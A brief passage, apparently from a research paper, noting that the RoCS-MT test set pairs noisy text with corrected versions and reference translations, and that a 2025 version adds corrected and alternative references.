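Peters and Martins wanted a test set that combined each noisy text with a corrected version and a reference translation, but knew of none. RoCS-MT, from 2023, has all three. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes a new version with corrected and alternative references, which should reduce the penalty for correct translations that differ in style.
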